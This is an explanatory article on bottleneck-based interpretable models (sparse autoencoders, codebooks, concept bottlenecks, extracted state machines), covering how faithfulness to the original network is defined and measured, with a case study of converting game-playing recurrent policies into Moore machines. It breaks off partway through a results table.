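# How faithful are bottleneck-based interpretable models to the computations they replace?

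## What bottleneck models are and what it means for one to be faithful

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its hidden activations, and passes it to the next layer. In a language model, the list can contain thousands of numbers. A person learns little from reading them because a single position in the list often responds to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem, called polysemanticity, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A bottleneck is a layer that limits how much information gets through. Engineers have long used bottlenecks for compression. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained networks, use them in the hope that whatever gets through will be simple enough to read.

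### Four ways to narrow a layer

The traditional way to create a bottleneck is to give a layer few units. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the standard case, the autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input. If the middle layer were as wide as the input, the network could copy the input, so designers make the layer smaller to force a concise description. Reducing the size alone does little to make the layer readable, since even three continuous numbers can take infinitely many values.

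A designer can instead restrict the values a layer can take. The layer may stay wide, but its activation vector must match one vector from a finite list, so the model is always in one of a limited number of discrete states.

A concept bottleneck model restricts what its bottleneck units can represent. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the species from those concepts.

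The last method limits how many units are active at once. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector from a few active features out of a large learned set, where a feature is a direction in the space of activations that, with luck, corresponds to a concept. In the notation of Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, it computes

SAE(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h

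where h is the original activation vector, φ switches most features off, and training sets the matrices W and offsets b. The hidden layer here is far wider than the layer it reads, so a sparse autoencoder narrows by sparsity and not by width. One that Ladner and Althoff retrained for GPT-2, an older language model whose layers pass on 768 numbers, used about 14 active features per input. A transcoder has the same form but a different target: it takes a layer's input and tries to reproduce that layer's output.

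Šekrst and Geld point out that this training objective doesn't favor readable features over unreadable ones, and that a person or another model has to label the features afterwards. A concept bottleneck model has the advantage of labels from the start, but its units may still carry information that the labels don't describe.

### Vector quantisation and state machines

Vector quantisation is the usual way to restrict values. It replaces a continuous activation vector with the nearest entry of a learned list, the codebook. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, write the rule as

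output = e_k, where k minimises ‖h − e_k‖

A layer of two units might have a codebook with the entries A = (4, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (1, 1), and pass on whichever entry is nearest to its activation. The activation (3, 1) lies 1.41 from A, 3.61 from B and 2 from C, so the layer passes on (4, 0). The activation (5, −1) also lies 1.41 from A and further from the others, so the layer passes on (4, 0) again. An observer can record the state as the single letter A, but later layers receive the same vector for both inputs, so the difference between them is lost.

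Van den Oord and colleagues compressed colour images of 128 by 128 pixels into 32 by 32 grids of entries from a codebook of 512, which used about 42.6 times fewer bits. The reconstructed images looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

Some codebooks combine several entries. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) selects the k entries whose directions best match the activation and adds them together. With k = 2, the activation (3, 1) in the example becomes A + C = (5, 1). Raising k loosens the bottleneck and makes the description of the state longer.

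Training adjusts a network using gradients, which measure how a small change in each activation would change the error. A nearest-entry lookup has no useful gradient because a small change in its input usually doesn't change which entry is chosen. The straight-through estimator works around this problem by copying the gradient at the lookup's output back to its input, as if the lookup had returned its input unchanged.

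Discrete states become more informative when a model works through a sequence, because one can then ask how each state leads to the next. A Moore machine is a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed output and each input symbol determines the next state. This one reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even:

| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
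| E (start) | even | E | O |
| O | odd | O | E |

On the string 1011 it moves from E to O, stays in O, returns to E and ends in O, with the output "odd". The table fully specifies the machine. A recurrent network carries an activation vector from each step of a sequence to the next. If its inputs and that vector can take only finitely many values, someone can write out a table for it too. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work in the 1990s that extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks. Quantised bottleneck insertion, a later method, does something similar for networks that play games.

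### Replacement models and built-in bottleneck models

The same narrow layer can raise quite different questions depending on how it got there.

To build a replacement model, a researcher takes a network already trained without constraints, fits a readable model to it, and substitutes that model for all or part of the network. Most sparse autoencoders and transcoders for language models are used this way. Ladner and Althoff stress that a claim that some feature of a language model "fires for" a landmark is often a claim about the replacement model. A replacement model is faithful to the extent that its readable states and steps match those that produce the original network's behaviour.

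A built-in bottleneck model learns its task with the bottleneck already in place, as concept bottleneck models typically do. It has no original model to match, so faithfulness here means that the concepts in the readable layer account for the whole decision. This fails if information bypasses the layer, or if a concept's predicted value contains information beyond the concept itself, which is called leakage. For example, a model might assign "red wing" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another, although both have red wings. Later layers can use that difference to tell the species apart, but a person who reads "red wing: yes" would miss it. Auditors have devised several measures of leakage.

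Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against assuming that a built-in model is faithful by construction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on language-processing models, they argue that calling something "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any other. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a network weights some input words over others. Researchers had considered attention weights inherently interpretable until several later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the networks reach their answers.

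The codebook models of Tamkin and colleagues fall somewhere between the two types. The team inserted codebooks into a trained network, then continued training the whole network on its original task. Performance was significantly worse when they froze the network and fitted only the codebooks. So the network had to adapt to the bottleneck, and the codes primarily describe the adapted network. Good task performance does not show how well they describe the original one.

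### Same answers, different steps

Four properties are easy to confuse. Task accuracy is how often a model's answers are correct. Behavioural fidelity is how often, or how closely, a replacement model's outputs match the original network's, whether or not they are correct. Faithfulness is a stronger property, which requires the readable states and steps to correspond to those that produce the behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation.

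High fidelity to a network does not guarantee accuracy on the data. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear models to trained networks on prediction tasks with synthetic and real data. It reports that in several settings the linear models tracked the networks' outputs closely but predicted the data worse than the networks did, and in some cases worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

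The gap between fidelity and faithfulness is harder to see from outputs alone. Suppose the original network decides whether a string has an odd number of 1s by reading it from right to left, and the replacement is the Moore machine above, which reads from left to right. Order doesn't affect the count, so the two agree on every string and no test of outputs can distinguish them. But they pass through different states. Halfway through 1011, the machine has read 1 and 0 and is in state "odd", while the network has read the final two 1s and is in state "even".

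An intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state, can distinguish them. When both process a second string, 0011, each is in the state "even" halfway through. If both then process 1011 again, but with their halfway states replaced by that "even", the machine still has to read 1 and 1 and ends at "even", while the network still has to read 0 and 1 and ends at "odd". Anyone using the machine to explain the network would have predicted the wrong result.

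Barez and colleagues call the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. A replacement may contain features and pathways that do not exist in the original, and failing to find a mechanism in the replacement does not show that the original lacks it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the intermediate activations given by the explanation closely match the model's, layer by layer, over some distribution of data.

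*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes a weaker standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This property is useful and easy to test, but the left-to-right machine would also count as fully faithful under this standard.

A coarse description can still be faithful. For example, a network might read its input from left to right and keep a running count of the 1s. The two-state machine keeps only whether the count is odd or even, but each of its steps still corresponds to a step of the network, because its state flips whenever the count goes up by one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so one mechanism can have several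 interpretations. A faithful replacement must preserve the transitions between the states it distinguishes.

Plausibility is also a separate property, because it depends on how convincing the reader finds an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. They conclude that neither human ratings nor users' performance is evidence of faithfulness. A convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that someone will reoffend may leave a judge worse off than no explanation would.

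### Faithfulness in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. They observed that researchers kept refuting interpretation methods by counterexample, and they expected this to continue indefinitely. An interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means, by the pigeonhole principle, that it will differ from that reasoning on some inputs. Under a strict standard, every interpretation would therefore count as unfaithful, and researchers couldn't use the standard to tell better interpretations from worse ones.

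The pigeonhole argument doesn't seem to work as a general proof. It shows that a shorter description must treat some different cases as the same, but the two-state machine does this with all odd counts and never gives a wrong answer because of it. Pessimism is more reasonable for large networks, where nobody knows in advance which details don't affect the output.

They propose replacing the binary standard with two ways of grading faithfulness. The first is by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. The second is by region of the input space, so that one can trust an interpretation for some kinds of input and not for others. They left the formulas to others, and Ladner and Althoff supply one for grading by region. Ladner and Althoff call a replacement δ-equivalent to the original layer if, for every activation in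 a specified neighbourhood, each coordinate of its output is within δ of the correct value. This limits the worst-case error in that neighbourhood as well as the average, but how small δ must be is still a matter of judgement.

Gabriel Goh, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gave a weaker working definition in a comment under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 forum post by evhub. Goh placed faithfulness on a spectrum and suggested that an interpretable network qualifies if it can act as a drop-in replacement for the original "with no impact on final accuracy". He added that his team had no interest in mere approximations, but his definition admits them, because equal accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity, let alone matching steps. For example, two networks that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly disagree on 20 of them if they have no errors in common.

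### How researchers measure it

Output agreement is the share of inputs on which the replacement and the original give the same answer. It is easy to understand but rather coarse. If the original assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two answers and the replacement assigns 0.6 and 0.4, they still count as agreeing.

KL divergence compares the full probabilities. With p for the original and q for the replacement,

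KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

summed over the possible answers y. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms it comes to about 0.23 in the case just given.

Reconstruction error looks inside the network. It is the average difference between an activation and its version after the bottleneck, usually as a squared distance. Because the raw number depends on the scale of the activations, Barez and colleagues divide it by the error of a trivial method that always returns the average activation:

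unexplained variance = mean ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean ‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average. An unexplained variance of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than the trivial method. For the activations (3, 1), (5, −1) and (0, 4) and the three-entry codebook above, the squared errors are 2, 2 and 1, and the unexplained variance is 0.20. The codebook explains 80% of the variance, but if the next layer responds to whether the second number is positive, replacing (3, 1) with (4, 0) flips one response in three. This can happen because reconstruction error weights all differences by size, and the network may depend on a small one.

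Intervention tests check the steps directly. Overwriting a halfway state in the odd-even example is an interchange test. Barez and colleagues also define necessity, the share of performance the network loses when researchers disable a set of components, and sufficiency, the share it keeps when only those components are active. These tests come closest to what faithfulness requires, but they have weaknesses. Scores depend on how drastic the interventions are. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that swapping a tenth of the internal coordinates tests a different claim from swapping half of them. Interventions also put the network into an artificial condition, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) warns that a candidate mechanism can score well because it happens to suit the substituted signals rather than because the intact network uses it.

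A faithfulness score therefore means little unless we know how it was computed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks such scores down into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the results. Two studies that differ on any of these may report different scores for the same model even if neither is mistaken.

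### The two claims

Advocates of bottleneck models claim that they generalise better out of distribution, meaning that they perform better on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. The argument is that a model that can pass on only a little information should ignore accidental detail. Advocates also claim that the model's readable states are faithful, in whichever of the two senses applies.

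For replacement models, the claims can conflict. Suppose the count in the network with the running count sticks at 100. On strings with up to 100 ones, the two-state machine gives the same answers as the network. On a string with 101 ones, the machine correctly answers "odd", but the network answers "even". The machine generalises better than the network, but it misrepresents what the network does on that input.

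## Theory: what compression loses and when fewer states should generalise

### When finitely many states are enough

The two-state machine for odd and even counts keeps everything its task requires, however long the string. Other tasks need more states, and some need infinitely many. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite-state machines, gives the number a task needs. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation gets the same outputs after either one. Equivalent histories can share a state, but any others need separate states because some continuation requires different outputs after each. The smallest machine for a task therefore has one state for each group of equivalent histories, and if there are infinitely many groups, no finite machine can do the task.

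Nested brackets show how quickly the number of groups can grow. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, studied correctly nested strings with k types of bracket and at most m brackets open at once. All that matters about a history is the ordered list of brackets still open. That list is the same after "([" and after "([()", so these two histories share a state. It is different after "[(", because the continuation "])" correctly completes "([" but not "[(". Counting the possible lists of each length gives the number of states:

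1 + k + k² + … + k^m

With two types of bracket and a maximum depth of three, the machine needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states, plus one more if it must also reject badly formed strings. Hewitt and colleagues give the formula k^(m+1) − 1, which is exact only for two types. With three types and a depth of two, their formula gives 26 instead of the correct 13, though this doesn't affect their conclusions about memory.

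Every finite-state machine fails if brackets can nest arbitrarily deep. With two types of bracket, a machine needs 511 states to handle a depth of 8 and 1,023 to handle a depth of 9. If it has only 1,000, two different lists of open brackets must share a state at a depth of 9, and the machine will treat some continuation wrongly for one of them. Recurrent networks with finite precision are also finite-state machines, so they have the same limit. Hewitt and colleagues note that a network with d hidden units, each stored in p bits, has at most 2^(pd) states. For 100 units of 16 bits, that is 2^1600, and a transition table of that size would be too large for anyone to read.

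A state table extracted from a recurrent network could also be correct in every row and still leave out the rule that generates the rows. Hewitt and colleagues prove that such a network can store the open brackets in slots, adding and removing them by the same rule whatever the other slots contain. For 100,000 types of bracket nested up to three deep, a design with one unit per state needs about 10^20 units, while their slot design for an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, needs 150.

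State equivalence also suggests a way to test a trained model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) proposes two measures for tasks whose true states are known. The compression measure takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model treats them alike. The distinction measure takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that separate them. A model with too few states should do badly on distinction, while one that retains irrelevant history should do badly on compression.

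### How much a narrow layer can carry

A layer of B units, each with L allowed values, has L^B possible states and can pass on at most B log₂ L bits. Eight units with three values each have 3^8 = 6,561 states, or about 12.7 bits. With two types of bracket, this is enough to track nesting to a depth of 11, which takes 4,095 states, but not 12, which takes 8,191. These figures are upper limits, since a trained layer may never use most of its states, and if it uses some much more often than others, it carries fewer bits on average.

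What the layer drops, later layers can't restore. Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures how many bits knowing A provides about B. If a network computes H from an input X, and a bottleneck then computes Z from H alone, the data-processing inequality states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;H)

The same applies to anything computed from Z, so no later layer, however powerful, could separate (3, 1) from (5, −1) in the earlier codebook example. This holds only if all information passes through the code. A connection around the bottleneck can carry the missing detail. The model then keeps its performance, but the code no longer fully explains that performance.

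Losing information is harmless if the task doesn't need it. The information-bottleneck objective, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, expresses this as a trade-off. It chooses a code Z for the input X that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where Y is the correct answer and β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth compared with a bit of compression. An ideal code is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in X that bears on Y, and minimal, meaning that it keeps nothing else.

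*When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) explains why researchers should test both properties. Earlier work had trained a network to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues, frozen it, and attached it to a larger network that received a third cue. The combined network performed optimally, but it would also have passed this test if the frozen part had only copied its inputs, so the result did not show that the frozen part had computed probabilities. Because mutual information is very hard to estimate in neural networks, Kalburge and Lengyel trained separate networks to recover either the probabilities or the raw inputs from the hidden activations. They concluded that the task-trained networks had re-encoded their inputs rather than reducing them to the relevant probabilities.

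These were small networks on simple tasks, but the result matters for replacement models because a network that performs a task well may still keep information the task doesn't need. A bottleneck fitted to it can then impose compression that the original doesn't perform.

### How a compressed model loses fidelity

A replacement can have a low average error and still lose a rare state. Suppose a driving controller is in its braking state in 1 step out of 1,000. One coordinate of its activation is 2 in that state and 0 otherwise, and the remaining coordinates have a total variance of 1. A replacement reproduces the other coordinates perfectly but always sets this one to 0. Its mean squared error is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, so it explains 99.6% of the variance, and its outputs agree with the original's in 99.9% of steps, but it never brakes. Training on average error encourages this because an extra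 codebook entry usually reduces the error more by refining a common state than by representing a rare one.

Small errors can also compound. If a replacement has an independent 1% chance of entering a wrong state at each step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

To keep the chance of at least one error in 100 steps below 5%, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.05%. The effect of an error depends on how long it stays in the system's state. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step. If the output depends only on the latest symbol, the answer after 100 steps is wrong 1% of the time. In the odd-even machine, a wrong flip persists until another cancels it, so the final answer is wrong about 43% of the time. These figures assume independent errors, but real errors are rarely independent because one mistake can put the model in a situation where the next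 is more likely.

In *State-Reification Networks* (2019), Lamb, Binas and colleagues measured this sort of drift in an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia text. They fitted an autoencoder to the model's hidden states, then let the model continue from its own output. The autoencoder's reconstruction error rose to 103% of its usual level after 50 steps, 112% after 180 and 134% after 300, so the hidden states were moving away from those seen in training. A replacement fitted to states seen in training would have had less and less relevant data as the model continued.

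The third problem is that minimising the number of states, though a good way to describe what a model does, can obscure why it does it. This loss does not show in the outputs. Suppose a lending model refuses 10 of every 100 applicants, 6 because of low income and 4 because of missed payments, and has a separate internal state for each reason. A replacement merges the two states into one called "refuse". It agrees with the original on all 100 applicants, and the KL divergence is zero. The two states are also equivalent under the Myhill–Nerode theorem, because no continuation separates them. But if the refused applicants had clean payment records, the original would approve 4 of the 10, and we cannot work this out from the merged state.

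### What snapping to a code repairs

Discarding detail can also remove noise. If the two closest codes are a distance d apart, snapping each activation to its nearest code removes any noise smaller than d/2, because the original code is still the nearest. In the three-entry codebook from before, the closest entries are B = (0, 3) and C = (1, 1), which are 2.24 apart, so snapping corrects any deviation smaller than 1.12 from an entry.

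Suppose a recurrent network's state should stay at B but drifts by 0.05 towards C at every step. After 23 steps, it is closer to C than to B. Snapping after every step returns it to B each time, so the error never exceeds 0.05. But if a single disturbance pushes the state past the midpoint, snapping moves it exactly to C and increases the error.

Lamb and colleagues use a softer form of this idea. They train an additional network to pull hidden states towards those that were common in training, reasoning that later layers have only learned to handle familiar states. The method naturally suits the odd-even task, which needs just two states. They also tested it on deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. For strings of length l, this requires the network to distinguish roughly 2l states, and merging neighbouring ones could lose the count. The method did at least as well as ordinary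 recurrent networks at every length from 11 to 35, but it had no advantage on long strings that were new to it.

Snapping is safe when the underlying states are discrete. If a network stores a continuous quantity, such as a distance, some of what the bottleneck removes as noise is information the network was using.

### Why fewer states might help on new inputs

Learning theory offers a standard argument for small models. If a learner picks one model from a set of |H| candidates and it fits all N training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples is at most

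(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / N

There are 64 two-state machines with two input symbols, two outputs and a fixed starting state. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.7% for these machines and about 18% for 15-state machines with four input symbols and two outputs. Having fewer candidates makes it less likely that one fits the training data by luck.

Vuong (2025), in *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning*, derives a similar trade-off for codebooks. Adding codes never lowers the best attainable accuracy, but the number of examples needed to guarantee a given maximum gap between training and test error grows with the square of the number of codes. Going from 64 codes to 512 multiplies that number of examples by 64. Since these are upper bounds, they don't show that a smaller codebook will do better in practice.

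They also assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which is false out of distribution. A result about finite-state machines supports the claim more directly. If two machines have n₁ and n₂ states and agree on every string of length up to n₁ + n₂ − 2, they agree on all strings. So a learned two-state machine that matches the two-state odd-even rule on every string of up to two symbols will also match it on strings of a million symbols, because longer strings only reuse the same four transitions. For two 15-state machines, the required length is 28. This gives good reason to expect a small machine to extrapolate to longer inputs, provided that the true rule has few states, the training data cover the short strings, and the new inputs use the same symbols.

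The case for compression is weaker when the shift involves misleading cues rather than length. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) considers data from several environments, such as photographs taken in different places. Invariant features, such as an animal's shape, have the same relation to the label in every environment, while spurious features, such as a green pasture behind a cow, are related to the label in the training data, but this relation can change.

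One of their examples has a single invariant feature, which is 0 or 1 and equals the label. A spurious feature matches it most of the time, say 90%. Consider a classifier that answers 1 when

invariant + 0.5 × spurious > 0.75

It classifies every training example correctly, including those where the two features disagree. But if the spurious feature takes the value 2 in a new environment, it outputs 1 even when the invariant feature is 0. Ordinary training does not rule out this classifier, but an information bottleneck does, because the invariant feature alone also gives zero error and takes only 1 bit to represent, while both features together take about 1.47 bits.

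Ahuja and colleagues then construct the opposite case, in which the label depends on whether two invariant features differ, and random noise flips the label 25% of the time. The invariant features take 2 bits and allow 75% accuracy, while a spurious feature takes 1 bit and matches the label 90% of the time in training. A bottleneck favours features that take few bits and predict well in training, so it selects the spurious one, whose accuracy falls to 10% in an environment where its relation to the label reverses.

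Their solution combines the bottleneck with an invariance constraint, which requires the same predictor to be optimal in every training environment. They prove that the combination works for linear models, both when the invariant features contain all the information the inputs carry about the label and when they contain only some of it. The proofs need further assumptions, including, for classification, that any value the invariant features take in a new environment also appeared in training. Without this assumption, if the training classes are cleanly separated, several boundaries fit the data equally well and no algorithm is guaranteed to choose the right one.

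The experiments only partly bear this out. These are average error rates on two of their artificial classification problems:

| Problem | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant features fully informative, 3 environments | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Invariant features fully informative, 6 environments | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Invariant features partly informative, 6 environments | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

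The bottleneck works very well where the theory predicts it should, and helps little when the invariant features are only partly informative (the results in the last row also vary a lot between runs). The combined method fails on the second problem despite the theorem, which concerns ideal solutions rather than the ones reached in training. These results are also only weak evidence about readable models, because Ahuja and colleagues penalised the variance of the model's output as a stand-in for its information content, and their models have no codebook or named concepts.

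### Improving on a network or representing it

Suppose the classifier above, with its weight of 0.5 on the spurious feature, is the original network, and a researcher fits a one-bit replacement that keeps only the invariant feature. The two agree on every training example, but when the spurious feature is 2 and the invariant feature is 0, the replacement is right and the original is wrong. The replacement is the better predictor, but it doesn't show that the original relies on the spurious feature, which is probably what an auditor most needs to know.

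The conflict has a simple numerical form. If the original is correct on a fraction a of some set of inputs and the replacement on a fraction b, they must disagree on at least |a − b| of them:

behavioural fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

If the original scores 70% on unfamiliar inputs and the replacement scores 90%, they agree on at most 80% of those inputs. A replacement that greatly outperforms its original on a set of inputs therefore cannot also imitate it closely there. The same conflict arises with snapping, because a machine that corrects the original's drift on long sequences will not reproduce the mistakes that the drift causes.

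Fitting the replacement to the original's outputs rather than the correct answers reduces the problem on the inputs used for fitting. The replacement may still differ from the original on other inputs, because many replacements can match the original on the fitted inputs and a tight bottleneck favours the simplest. Models with a built-in bottleneck avoid the conflict, but they can learn their own shortcuts.

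### Causal abstraction as a test of correspondence

To test for matching steps, researchers need a definition of when a simple model corresponds to a complicated one on the inside. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, supply one. Let L be the detailed network and H the simple model. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

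τ(result of L under I) = result of H under ω(I)

In words, intervening on the network and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. For the network that keeps a running count of 1s, τ can map the count to "odd" or "even". Overwriting the count with 7, reading the rest of the string and then applying τ gives the same result as setting the two-state machine to "odd" and reading the rest, so the machine is an abstraction of the network. If the count stops increasing at 100, the equation fails for strings that reach the limit.

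Geiger and colleagues show that such a translation can always be broken down into dropping some variables, grouping others and merging values. A codebook merges values. In their example of how merging can go wrong, a variable X is 0 or 1, and Y is X + 2. If the simple model merges both values of X into "true", it can't determine whether Y is 2 or 3, although the original always can. By contrast, if a bird pecks at any shade of red, a model that merges crimson and scarlet loses nothing relevant to the pecking.

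In practice, researchers use interchange interventions, which replace some internal values from a base input with those from a source input, like the halfway swap in the odd-even example. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The candidate algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Suppose only the first pair matches in the base input, so the answer is "false", and the second pair matches in the source input. If the network follows the algorithm, swapping in the source activations that are supposed to represent the second check should change its answer to "true".

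Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary output agreement. Uninformative swaps can therefore inflate the score. If half the swaps leave the algorithm's answer unchanged, a network that solves the task still scores 50% when the swapped activations have no effect on its output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* also notes that most experiments compare only outputs or scores after an intervention, although the definition covers internal states too.

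The rare-state problem also arises when errors are averaged. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction by choosing a measure of distance, a distribution over interventions and a statistic to summarise the result. One of their examples compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. For random digits, the average discrepancy is 4.5, although the discrepancy is 0 in 55% of cases and 10 in the rest. Others have proposed using the maximum discrepancy instead, which would rule out the controller that never brakes but would also reject a replacement over one unimportant mistake.

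How strict the definition is also depends on which maps it allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map from activations to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language task with randomly initialised language models, so the accuracy came from the map rather than from anything the models had learned.

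Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only linear maps, but that assumes networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store symbol sequences in a clearly non-linear way. It also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that even linear maps can mislead. A language model correctly chooses "is" or "are", and an added unit records the subject's grammatical gender but connects to nothing. Gender is stored as −3 for masculine or +3 for feminine, and number as −1 for singular or +1 for plural. A researcher looks for a gender feature along the diagonal between the two directions. The base input is singular masculine, (−3, −1), and the source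 input is singular feminine, (3, −1). Replacing the base's diagonal component with the source's changes the base to (0, 2). The number coordinate is now positive, so the model outputs "are". Gender therefore appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender unit.

The same 2026 paper reports such spurious features in pretrained models too, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. This error is somewhat less likely with a codebook or sparse autoencoder if the researcher fits it before intervening and doesn't search for the map that scores best. It could still happen if two properties usually occur together in the training data, because a single code may then point partly along the directions for both, and swapping it would change both properties.

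## Case studies: game-playing networks converted into state machines

A single frame of a video game doesn't show which way objects are moving, so networks that play such games are often recurrent. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) suspected that the network's memory, a vector of activations, often stores only a few discrete facts. Their method, quantised bottleneck insertion, converts a trained recurrent policy (a recurrent network that chooses actions) into a Moore machine that may be small enough to draw. They had tried training networks with discrete memory directly on Atari games, but none performed well, so they started from unconstrained networks that did.

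The networks in this study are tiny by today's standards, with 32 memory units for Atari, and the study is now mostly of historical interest. It is still useful because a 2021 follow-up, partly by the same team, re-examined this kind of machine and reached rather different conclusions about what the policies were doing.

### The conversion, step by step

At each time step, the policy computes features from the current screen, uses them to update its memory vector, and chooses an action from the memory. Koul and colleagues convert it in six steps:

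1. Run the trained policy and record its feature and memory vectors.
2. Train one autoencoder on the feature vectors and another on the memory vectors. The units in each middle layer can only take the values −1, 0 and +1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the network, so that it works with the rebuilt vectors instead of the originals.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the combined network to give the same action probabilities as the original.
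5. Run the converted network and write every transition into a table, with a row for each memory code and a column for each observation code.
6. Minimise the machine by merging states that the outputs never distinguish.

For Atari, they made the recordings in step 1 more varied by switching partway through each run to a version of the policy that acted at random 30% of the time.

The three-valued units in step 2 need a special activation function, because an ordinary one rarely settles on 0. With the common function tanh, an input of 0.6 gives 0.54, which rounds to 1. Koul and colleagues instead use

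φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

which is flat around zero. The same input now gives 0.33 and rounds to 0. Training passes gradients through the rounding with the straight-through estimator.

In step 4, they found that matching the original network's action probabilities was much more stable than matching only the action it chose. This target also suits their goal of representing the original network rather than getting the best score.

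To see how minimisation works, suppose the odd-even machine has two copies of each state, E1 and E2 for "even" and O1 and O2 for "odd". A 1 switches between even and odd, and a 0 switches between the copies. The copy number never affects the output, so minimisation merges E1 with E2 and O1 with O2, which leaves the original two states. Koul and colleagues also merge observation codes that always have the same effect.

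The table in step 5 contains only transitions that occurred during the runs. If an observation never occurred in a given state, that cell stays empty. The minimisation algorithm the paper cites (Paull and Unger, 1959) handles incomplete tables and can treat an empty cell in whatever way lets it merge more states. The small machine therefore has to match the converted network only on the transitions in the data, which is a weaker equivalence than the one in the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

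### Tests with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest possible state machine. In their Mode Counter tasks, the environment is in one of four hidden modes, and the network earns a reward only if it picks the action for the current mode at every step. In one version, Amnesia, each observation reveals the mode, so the network needs no memory. In Blind, observations reveal nothing, so the network has to count steps to keep track of a fixed sequence of modes. In Tracker, an observation is informative only when a mode begins, so the network has to remember the mode and count how long it has lasted.

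The network for each task was converted four times, each with a different combination of code sizes. In 11 of the 12 conversions, minimisation produced the correct machine, with 4 states for Amnesia and 10 each for Blind and Tracker. The machines also show how the policies use memory. The Blind machine has a single observation symbol, so the input cannot affect it. In the Amnesia machine, the next state depends only on the observation.

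The exception was Tracker with four units in each code, which gave a machine with 50 states and 98% accuracy. Inserting either autoencoder alone left performance perfect, so the failure came from their combined errors.

The Tomita grammars are a standard set of seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. Koul and colleagues trained a network on each, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and converted it with memory codes of 8 and 16 units. In this table, the arrows show the number of states before and after minimisation:

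| Rule for accepting a string | Original network | 8 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only 1s | 100% | 13 → 2, 100% | 28 → 2, 100% |
| 2. "10" repeated | 100% | 13 → 3, 100% | 14 → 3, 100% |
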